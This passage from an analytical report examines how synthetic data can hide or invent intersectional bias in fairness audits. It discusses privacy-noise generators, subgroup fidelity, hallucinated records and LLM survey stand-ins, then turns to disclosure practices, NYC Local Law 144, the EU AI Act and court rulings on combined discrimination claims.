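Three hypothetical towns, each with the lender approval rates in Table B, illustrate the assumption's effect. The four subgroups are equal in size, and applicants are either managers or clerks. In every town, half of the applicants in each subgroup other than Black women are managers, and the lender approves 80% of the managers and 40% of the clerks in those subgroups.

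| Why the lender approves fewer Black women | Real rate, Black women / others | Real contrast | Joined rate, Black women / others | Joined contrast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower savings within each occupation | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.55 / 0.55 | 0 |
| Partly savings, partly occupation | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.47 / 0.58 | −0.10 |
| All of them are clerks | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.40 / 0.60 | −0.20 |

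In the first town, half of the Black women are managers too, but their savings are lower, so the lender approves 60% of the Black women who are managers and 20% of those who are clerks. Joining the files spreads those rejections evenly over everyone in the same occupation, so the interaction disappears. In the last town, occupation explains the whole shortfall, so the joined data reproduce it exactly. The middle town is a mixture of the other two. A quarter of the Black women there are managers, and the lender approves 70% of them and 30% of the Black women who are clerks.

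The two files cannot show how much has been lost. In the first town, they are consistent with any approval rate for Black women from 0% to 100%. *Beyond Internal Data* leaves calculating such bounds to future work. An auditor who joins files should probably report the bounds, even when they are very wide.

The published results are much better than this example might suggest. On US income data, the ratio of selection rates between the sexes differed by as little as 0.002 between joined and real data. On the COMPAS data, which concern reoffending, the differences for race were 0.000 in the best case. But the shared columns were unusually informative. In the income data, one was "relationship", whose values include husband and wife and so nearly reveal a married person's sex. In COMPAS, one was a risk score. Both files also came from splitting the columns of a single dataset, so they described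 the same population, whereas clerks who apply for a loan may differ from clerks in the census.

The paper measured fairness for one attribute at a time. Because the second file contained both race and sex, the joined data could preserve an interaction between them that operates through the shared column, but no result shows whether it did. The best remedy is for the two files to share more columns, so that less has to be assumed independent of race and sex. Even a small sample with all the columns could show whether that assumption is badly wrong.

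### What privacy noise removes

Other auditors receive complete records but do not want to keep them. Yuan and Wang (2025), in *Quantitative Auditing of AI Fairness with Differentially Private Synthetic Data*, propose that the auditor generate synthetic records when the real ones arrive, delete the originals, and use the synthetic records for all later audits. Differential privacy limits how much any one person's record can affect the result. The generator does this by adding random noise to the tables it learns from. The parameter ε sets the limit, and a smaller ε means more privacy and more noise.

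Their generator learns a table of counts for each column and for selected pairs of columns. It selects the most strongly related pairs that together form a tree, a network without loops. With ten columns, a tree keeps nine of the 45 pairs. If race and gender are each linked directly to the outcome in this tree, the generated data cannot have an interaction between them on the log-odds scale, even if the real data did. If gender is only distantly connected to the outcome, even the overall gender gap can disappear.

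This seems to have happened in their experiments. For a random forest trained on US income data, the gap in selection rates between men and women was 0.193 on the real records and 0.011 on the synthetic ones. Yuan and Wang nevertheless conclude that the synthetic data are a good approximation, because the real and synthetic values differed by less than 0.1 on average across six fairness measures for every model and dataset. That standard is too easy to meet, since the six real values for the random forest average 0.092 and an audit that reported zero for every measure would have passed. The same is true for four of the five models they tested.

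They found that adding the pair of sex and outcome to the tables improved the results. For an intersectional audit, the equivalent would be a table of race, gender and outcome together. But noise affects small cells most. One of their example tables has 8,254 African American men and 8 Asian women. Noise with a standard deviation of 10 would change the first count by about 0.1% and could reduce the second to zero.

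### Unequal quality across subgroups

Synthetic data reproduces small groups less accurately than large ones, even without privacy noise. *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation* (Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues, 2026) fitted several generators to about 490,000 US survey records and compared the synthetic and real tables separately for white men, white women, Black men and Black women. It measures error as the share of people who would have to move to a different cell for the two tables to match. The results below are for the AIM generator with privacy noise switched off.

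| Columns in each table | White men, one generator for all | Black women, one generator for all | White men, own generator | Black women, own generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.36% | 5.99% | 0.30% | 0.44% |
| 2 | 3.17% | 11.21% | 1.55% | 3.16% |
| 3 | 6.35% | 18.68% | 4.50% | 9.21% |
| 4 | 12.16% | 30.08% | 10.35% | 20.26% |

Each table covers a single subgroup, so even a one-column table describes a relationship between race, gender and a feature. When one generator was used for everybody, the error in the one-column tables was more than four times as large for Black women as for white men. Some of the difference in the lower rows is due to chance, because there were about ten times as many white people, and tables with many cells are noisier when they cover fewer people.

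Andrey and colleagues also generated data from known distributions to find the causes. Results were worse for groups with fewer records and for groups whose features had more complicated relationships than the generator could represent. They were worst for groups with both disadvantages. One reason was that the generator selected a structure that suited the majority.

Fitting a separate generator to each subgroup avoids that problem and greatly reduced the errors in the table. But separate generators can't borrow information from everyone else, which was the reason for using a generator on a small subgroup. This survey included tens of thousands of Black women; an auditor with 20 would have almost nothing to fit. Separate generators also perform poorly under strong privacy noise. With ε = 1, the three-column error for Black men was 17.86% with their own generator and 16.72% with a shared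 one.

More accurate tables do not guarantee more useful data. For the GreedyBayes generator, separate fitting cut the two-column error for Black men from 11.15% to 3.91%. But a classifier trained on the synthetic records ranked Black men less accurately, and its AUC loss relative to training on real data rose from 6.14 to 8.26 points.

### Missing groups and impossible people

An average error can hide the complete loss of a group. Lee, Hajisharif and Johnson (2025), in *The ontological politics of synthetic data*, made synthetic versions of 1990 US census records. The original records included people from 40 countries, but one of the first synthetic versions left out nine countries with few emigrants. They could adjust the generator to keep such groups only because they had known to look for them.

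Other errors appeared in combinations of columns. The real data had one husband recorded as female, and the synthetic data had 259. It also listed 333 people as both single and a husband or wife. It had no widowed women working in tech support, although the real data did. The synthetic data reproduced the combination of age, income and gender fairly well. Lee and colleagues call the errors intersectional hallucinations and conclude that no synthetic dataset is suitable for every purpose.

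An auditor will notice a missing subgroup when trying to count it, but invented combinations are harder to spot because they mix with the real ones. If some of the female husbands have men's incomes and occupations, they will raise the average approval rate for women and make the gender gap look smaller.

Pilgram, El Kababji and colleagues found in *Magnitude and Impact of Hallucinations in Tabular Synthetic Health Data* that hallucinated records did little harm to prediction. They used seven kinds of generator on samples from 12 large health datasets and counted a synthetic record as a hallucination if nobody in the full dataset matched it exactly. By this definition, 99.1% of the records in the median synthetic dataset were hallucinations. When they trained models on the synthetic records and tested them on real patients, the share of hallucinations made no detectable difference in most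 cases. Where it did, each extra percentage point lowered the AUC by at most 0.0002, so going from none to 100% would lower it by at most 0.02.

The definition partly explains this result. With dozens of columns, a new real patient would often have no exact match either, so most of these records may be plausible. The result does not mean that synthetic training data are as good as real data. For one of the two kinds of model trained, the median loss of AUC ranged from 0.016 to 0.187 across the 12 datasets, for reasons other than the hallucination rate.

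For an intersectional audit, the main limitation is that Pilgram and colleagues measured prediction for all patients together. Suppose a subgroup makes up 1% of patients, and errors in the synthetic data reduce a model's accuracy for that subgroup from 90% to 50%. Overall accuracy falls by only 0.4 percentage points. Their finding is good reason not to reject a synthetic dataset merely because it contains people who don't exist, but it provides little evidence about estimates for a small subgroup.

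### Language models as stand-ins for survey respondents

Some researchers skip the fitting and ask a language model to answer as a member of a small group. *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities* compares such answers from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, with 15 waves of a US opinion survey. Among real people, the opinions of a group defined by two attributes were close to the sum of each attribute's separate effect. The models mostly answered as if they had been given only one of the two attributes.

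The evidence comes from the models' errors. A model makes one characteristic error when it answers as a Black person and another when it answers as a Republican. If it used both attributes, its error for Black Republicans should resemble the sum of the two. In 75% to 82% of cases, one of the separate errors was a closer match than the sum. Noise alone would make a single error the closer match fairly often, so the researchers also ran the comparison on constructed data. For one of the models, a single error was the closer match 40% of the time when the effects truly added up, and 84% when the model ignored one attribute completely. The real models were therefore close to ignoring one attribute. Adding a third attribute, asking the model to consider both identities, and asking it to reason step by step all made almost no difference. The models most reliably ignored race and religion, which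 had the strongest effects on real opinions.

Such a stand-in can create an interaction as well as hide one. In Table A, where the effects are additive, a stand-in for a Black woman that reflects only one attribute has an approval rate of 0.5 instead of 0.4, and the contrast becomes 0.5 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1. An auditor would conclude that combining the two attributes reduces the disadvantage.

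The finding about real people is encouraging for fitted generators, which do best when a subgroup follows the same pattern as everyone else. But it covers only Americans' answers to multiple-choice questions between 2017 and 2021, and the effects of demographic traits may combine more simply for opinions than for incomes or loan decisions.

### Checking three-way and higher tables

Most checks of synthetic data compare single columns and pairs. *Beyond Internal Data* does this and adds a classifier to distinguish real records from synthetic ones. Comparing pairs is not enough, because a generator that turned the lowered version of Table B into Table A, which has the same means and correlations, would score perfectly on every pair. Yet the three-way tables differ by 5% on the measure Andrey and colleagues use, and the contrast changes from −0.2 to 0.

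A check of this kind can change the assessment of a generator. In *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?*, Rafe and Das (2026) tested synthetic records of fatal car crashes. Records from a Gaussian copula passed the checks of single columns but gave a borderline result (p = 0.105) on a test of whether relationships held after accounting for other columns. Records from a tree-based generator failed every such test. Panagiotou and colleagues had found that the same type of generator worked best in most cases for enlarging training data, so a generator's success at one task is weak evidence that it will succeed at another.

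The number of tables to check grows quickly with the number of columns per table. A dataset with 15 columns has 105 pairs, 455 triples and 1,365 sets of four. Lee and colleagues ask where the checking should stop. Most of these tables don't matter for an audit of race and gender, because only 13 triples and 78 sets of four contain both attributes. The triples show whether each feature has the right distribution in each subgroup. The audit needs the sets of four when the model combines two features, or when an error rate depends on both a feature and the outcome.

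For each table, the auditor should look at the four subgroups separately and compare the interaction contrasts in the real and synthetic data. A single average over all tables would obscure a poor fit for Black women if the fit for white men was good. To see how much difference chance would produce, the auditor can split the real records in half at random and compare the halves in the same way. Listing the combinations that occur in only one of the two datasets will reveal groups missing from the synthetic data and combinations found only there, such as women recorded as husbands. The classifier used to distinguish real from synthetic records is also more informative when the auditor runs it within each subgroup.

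These comparisons are weakest for small groups, where the stand-ins are most useful, because 20 real Black women provide little evidence of whether 10,000 artificial ones are realistic. A better test uses a large subgroup. If the data contain 2,500 white women, the auditor can hide all but 20, fit the generator, and compare the artificial white women with the hidden ones. Repeating this with different sets of 20 gives the typical error at that sample size.

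White women may be easier to imitate than Black women, so the auditor should repeat the test with a planted difference. If a quarter of the white women are poor, the auditor can raise the share to one half by deleting two thirds of those who are not poor. The auditor then hides all but 20 of the remaining women and fits the generator again. If only a quarter of the artificial women are poor, the generator has failed to reproduce the planted difference, and its estimate of zero contrast for Black women is not evidence that the real contrast is zero.

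## Synthetic results as evidence in fairness claims and bias-audit law

Researchers and auditors use synthetic data to support four kinds of claim about fairness, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Synthetic evidence that supports it |
|---|---|
| This measure misses this kind of bias | Data with that bias planted, on which the measure fails |
| This training method reproduces this bias | A model trained on planted bias, whose predictions match the planted rates |
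| This model responds to these labels | Quartets, or a factorial design, sent to the finished model |
| This system harms these people | None on its own |

A single counterexample proves that a measure misses a kind of bias. Tables A and C, which contain no real applicants, were enough to show that the worst-case ratio cannot identify an interaction. Showing that a measure works is harder, because a measure that detects the planted bias might still miss a smaller one or one with a different pattern.

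A claim about a training method depends on the method's settings. Whether a decision tree learns the interaction in Table C depends on when its algorithm stops splitting, so a report on trees should state the stopping rule.

A finding from quartets or a factorial design applies only to the labels, prompts and model version tested. The model may also behave differently in use than on inputs it can recognise as a test.

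A claim of harm also needs the real population, the real decision and a judgement. Suppose quartets show that a résumé-screening model takes 4 points off Black women's scores and nobody else's. An employer interviews everyone who scores at least 70, and 500 Black women apply. If 50 of them would have scored at least 70 but less than 74 without the penalty, they lose an interview. At another employer with the same cut-off, where no Black woman's unpenalised score falls in that range, nobody loses an interview. An auditor can measure the penalty with quartets, but needs the real applicants' scores and the real cut-off to count the lost interviews. Somebody then has to judge whether losing an interview wronged those applicants.

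A system can also harm people without responding to labels. For example, the income-only lender would pass a test that uses quartets of applicants who differ only in race and gender.

### Circular assumptions

A researcher who tests an audit on generated data chooses which biases to include and then checks whether the audit finds them. A clean result applies only to the scenarios tried, because the data include only the biases the researcher thought of.

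Suppose a lender lowers the approval rate for Black women over 50 by 20 percentage points and raises it for younger Black women by 20. If the two age groups are the same size, the interaction contrast for race and gender is zero. A researcher who generates only race and gender cannot plant this bias, and an audit that passed every two-attribute test could still miss it. Ten attributes have 45 pairs and 120 triples, so nobody is likely to try every combination at every size.

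If an audit finds the planted bias in all 100 datasets generated from one scenario, the researcher can be 95% confident that it misses that bias less than about 3% of the time in that scenario. Generating more datasets from the same scenario provides no information about scenarios the researcher left out. A partial remedy is for one team to plant the biases and another to run the audit without knowing what they are.

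How much the assumptions matter depends on the kind of synthetic data. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* distinguishes three:

| Kind | How people make it | Example from earlier sections |
|---|---|---|
| Transformed | Alter real records, usually to protect privacy | Records generated with privacy noise |
| Augmented | Add artificial records to improve a real dataset | 10,000 stand-ins for 20 Black women |
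| Simulated | Generate records from assumptions, with little or no real data | Loan decisions from structural equations |

Transformed data can at best preserve what the real records contain, whereas augmented data can be closer to the truth than those records or further from it, depending on whether the assumptions used to create it are right. The article's example is a hiring algorithm that Amazon trained on past résumés, mostly from men, and that learned to penalize signs that an applicant was a woman. Adding artificial résumés for successful women might correct this, but somebody would have to decide what those résumés look like. The women Amazon had already hired may be a poor guide, because past bias may have affected which women it hired.

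The article also points out that noise is a sign that a result is unreliable. Replacing 20 real women with 10,000 artificial ones removes that sign.

### What a report should disclose

Whoever chooses the scenarios in a synthetic audit can influence its result. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) discusses the risk of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects data or models that make a system look fair. Suppose a synthetic audit detects a tool's bias 80% of the time. A vendor who runs five independent versions has a 67% chance that at least one will miss the bias, and could publish only that one.

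Four disclosures would make this harder:

1. **The equations**, including the noise and the coding of each attribute, which affects what a product term plants.
2. **The random seeds** and the number of datasets generated from each scenario.
3. **The range of every parameter tried.** With 10,000 people in four equal subgroups, a standard test almost always detects a contrast of 0.2 but detects one of 0.04 only about half the time. A report that gave only the result for 0.2 would hide this.
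4. **The failed cases**, including missed biases, false alarms and runs that produced no answer.

Kanubala and Valera publish their equations, the bias weights for each dataset, the random seed and their code. The article is hard to reproduce without the code because its list of settings conflicts with its equations. The list gives weights of 0.6 for savings and 0.8 for income, but the equations allow only 0 or 0.03. The list also includes noise in the loan decision, but the equation for that decision has none. They drew each dataset only once, so readers cannot see how much the scores vary by chance.

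Publishing a plan before the experiment also helps. Rahul and colleagues did so, which let readers see how much the result improved because the team later changed how it counted false alarms.

*Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* recommends that legal disclosure rules cover the assumptions behind synthetic data as well as the method. It also quotes a stricter suggestion from legal scholars Michal Gal and Orla Lynskey that, where a decision must be explainable, the law might allow synthetic data for training a model but not for testing it.

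### What auditors can learn from limited data

To support a claim of harm, an outside auditor needs information about real decisions, which the organisation under audit may not want to share. In *Access Denied*, Zaccour, Binns and Rocher (2025) simulated audits with different kinds of access. The auditor measured a racial gap in each of two models, one that predicts reoffending among people released from prison in Georgia and one that predicts public health insurance coverage in New York State.

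When the auditor received synthetic records instead of real ones, the estimates were poor and understated every real gap. For cases where the auditor could also obtain the model's predictions, the table shows how often estimates fell within the 95% confidence interval from the full real data.

| Data the auditor received | Small racial gap | Large racial gap |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic records, three generators | 7% or less | Under 1% |
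| A random 3% of the real records | 23–24% | 18–20% |

For the reoffending model, 3% of the real records is about 230 people, while each synthetic sample had 7,500. The results for the large gap may exaggerate the problem, because Zaccour and colleagues created that gap by reassigning 95% of the people with a positive prediction to the disadvantaged racial group. Such an artificial pattern may be unusually hard for a generator to learn. But the synthetic records also did badly on the small gaps, which come from the original data.

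Aggregate counts worked much better. Here the auditor received only each group's confusion matrix, which counts each type of correct and incorrect prediction, with random noise added to the counts for privacy. With more than 5,000 people, the results were reliable even at ε = 0.05, which is strong privacy protection. With 1,000 people, ε had to be about 0.5 to achieve this reliability.

For an intersectional audit, an organisation could release such a table for each of the four subgroups, and the auditor could calculate the interaction contrast directly from them. Small subgroups would still be a problem. At ε = 0.5, the noise in each count has a standard deviation of about 2.8 people. That noise hardly matters in a subgroup of 2,500, but in a subgroup of 20 it could easily move the approval rate by 14 percentage points.

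Counts like these have already served as legal evidence. Zaccour and colleagues describe how the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights used only confusion matrices to examine a fraud-detection algorithm for childcare benefits. Its analysis became evidence of indirect discrimination in proceedings against the government. But aggregate counts cannot show why a gap exists, so Zaccour and colleagues want them to supplement access to individual records.

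### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* requires a bias audit of automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for jobs or promotions. The law took effect in July 2023. The audit must test for unequal effects across the race, ethnicity and sex categories that employers report to the federal government. The rules of the Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, add a requirement to examine combinations of these categories.

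Under DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), an auditor must calculate selection rates by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The auditor then divides each rate by that of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. If the tool gives scores, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median. The notice includes a worked example with 2,571 applicants, and these are five of its 14 combined groups:

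| Group | Applicants | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 412 | 215 | 52.2% | 1.000 |
| Black men | 226 | 95 | 42.0% | 0.806 |
| White women | 385 | 197 | 51.2% | 0.981 |
| Black women | 164 | 75 | 45.7% | 0.876 |
| Native American or Alaska Native women | 17 | 7 | 41.2% | 0.789 |

The rules don't require an interaction contrast, but anyone can calculate it from the published rates. For the first four groups it is 45.7 − 42.0 − 51.2 + 52.2 = 4.7 percentage points. The standard error is 6.2 points, so the contrast could easily be due to chance.

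The last row shows a weakness in the rules, which give the smallest subgroups the least scrutiny. Only one of the 14 groups, Native American or Alaska Native women, has a ratio below 0.8, the threshold in the US guideline mentioned earlier. But an auditor may leave out the impact ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data, though the auditor must still publish the group's size and selection rate and justify the exclusion. This exception has a good statistical reason, since selecting one more of the 17 Native American or Alaska Native women would have raised their ratio to 0.90.

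Auditors must normally use historical data, meaning records from the tool's actual use. They may use test data, which can be synthetic, only if there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" audit. The published summary must then explain why the auditor used test data and how the auditor generated or obtained it.

The rules do not define "statistically significant". An employer may have enough records to measure the gap between men and women but too few to measure a gap for Black women. The rules do not specify whether the auditor could then use test data for Black women alone. They also set no standard for how realistic test data must be.

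These rules will probably remain in place for now. DCWP's *Regulatory Agenda for FY 2027* (2026) lists planned changes to the chapter that contains them, but none to the rules on hiring tools before July 2027.

### What reviews of the New York law found

Gerchick and colleagues collected 44 audit reports, covering 116 audits, that appeared between July 2023 and early November 2024. Test data featured in 16% of the reports. In one case the auditor generated fake applicants' scores with a random-number function. Random scores give every group the same chance of scoring above the median, so the impact ratios will be close to 1 unless a group is small. These ratios don't measure the hiring tool's bias, because the tool did not produce the scores. An auditor would have to run the tool on invented applicants to learn anything about it, as in the probing experiments. Another audit's test data gave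 every group exactly the same selection rate.

Real data had gaps too, with race or sex missing for some applicants in 83% of the audits. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each impact ratio could be if all the applicants with missing data belonged to the group in question and the tool had rejected them. In that extreme case, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8. If these applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the others, the figure was 28%.

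Even in the reported data, 53% of audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing men and women alone, so an audit by sex alone would have missed them all. The law does not require an employer to do anything about a low ratio, because it sets no threshold that a tool must meet.

Consumer Reports' *New Research* describes a search of 267 employers that found only 14 published audit reports. The researchers suspected that employers were more likely to publish favourable audits, since an unfavourable one could attract a lawsuit. The missing reports don't prove that employers broke the law, because, as *Null Compliance* (2024) points out, employers have wide discretion to decide whether the law covers their tool. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which employers should have published an audit.

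In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller published an audit that called DCWP's enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). A company blog post, *NYC Local Law 144 Enforcement Is Ramping Up in 2026*, reports that DCWP had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. It also reports that DCWP had received only two complaints in two years, and that staff on the city's complaint line correctly routed only three of the auditors' 12 test calls. DCWP accepted most of the recommendations, which included more proactive reviews.

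### The European condition on sensitive data

The European Union's AI Act reverses New York's order of preference. Organisations may use certain sensitive data to look for bias only if synthetic or other data would not be effective. These data include ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not gender or age, so in an audit of race and gender the restriction applies only to race.

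Article 10(5) of the original 2024 Act gave this permission to providers of high-risk systems and required them to record why other data could not achieve the purpose. The 2026 amendment moved the permission to a new Article 4a, extended it to more organisations, and kept the condition about synthetic data.

Whether synthetic data are "effective" should depend on the claim. Simulated data are the better way to test whether a measure can detect an interaction, so an organisation would struggle to justify using sensitive records for that. But they cannot show whether a lender's decisions disadvantage Black women, which requires data on the real decisions. Zaccour and colleagues' results are good evidence that synthetic copies of real records may not be effective for this either. Fitting a generator that reproduces ethnicity also requires processing real people's ethnicity, so a synthetic copy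 may only postpone the legal question.

### How courts have treated combined claims

Measuring an interaction is of limited use to a plaintiff if the court will not consider a combined claim. In *DeGraffenreid v. General Motors* (1976), the court worried that letting Black women combine race and sex claims would create a "super-remedy" that lawmakers had not intended. Other American courts have disagreed. In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it does not discriminate against Black men or white women.

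The EU's Court of Justice considered the question in *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016). David Parris, a lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the scheme required members to marry or enter a civil partnership before they turned 60. Irish law did not recognise same-sex civil partnerships until 2011, when Parris was 64. A heterosexual man of his age could have met the condition, as could a younger gay man.

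The court held that the scheme did not unlawfully discriminate by sexual orientation, because EU law left it to Ireland to decide whether and when to recognise same-sex partnerships. It also found no unlawful age discrimination, because EU law allows age limits in workplace pensions. It then held that combining the two grounds could not create a new category of discrimination when discrimination had not been established on either ground alone.

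Kanubala and Valera cite the case as a clear example of intersectional discrimination, without mentioning that Parris lost. By their own definitions, it is compounded discrimination. The share of people who could meet the condition is 1 among younger gay people and both heterosexual groups, and 0 among older gay people. The contrast is −1, but if the four subgroups are equal in size, there is also a gap of 50 percentage points by age and another by sexual orientation. The court rejected the separate claims because it considered the reasons for these gaps lawful, and no fairness measure could have determined whether they were.

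If applied to race and gender, the ruling would seriously hinder a claim against the lender in Table C, which has no gap by either attribute alone. EU law has since changed on pay. The 2023 Pay Transparency Directive, which member states had to put into national law by June 2026, expressly recognises discrimination based on a combination of sex and other protected grounds. It would not have helped Parris, because his claim combined age and sexual orientation.
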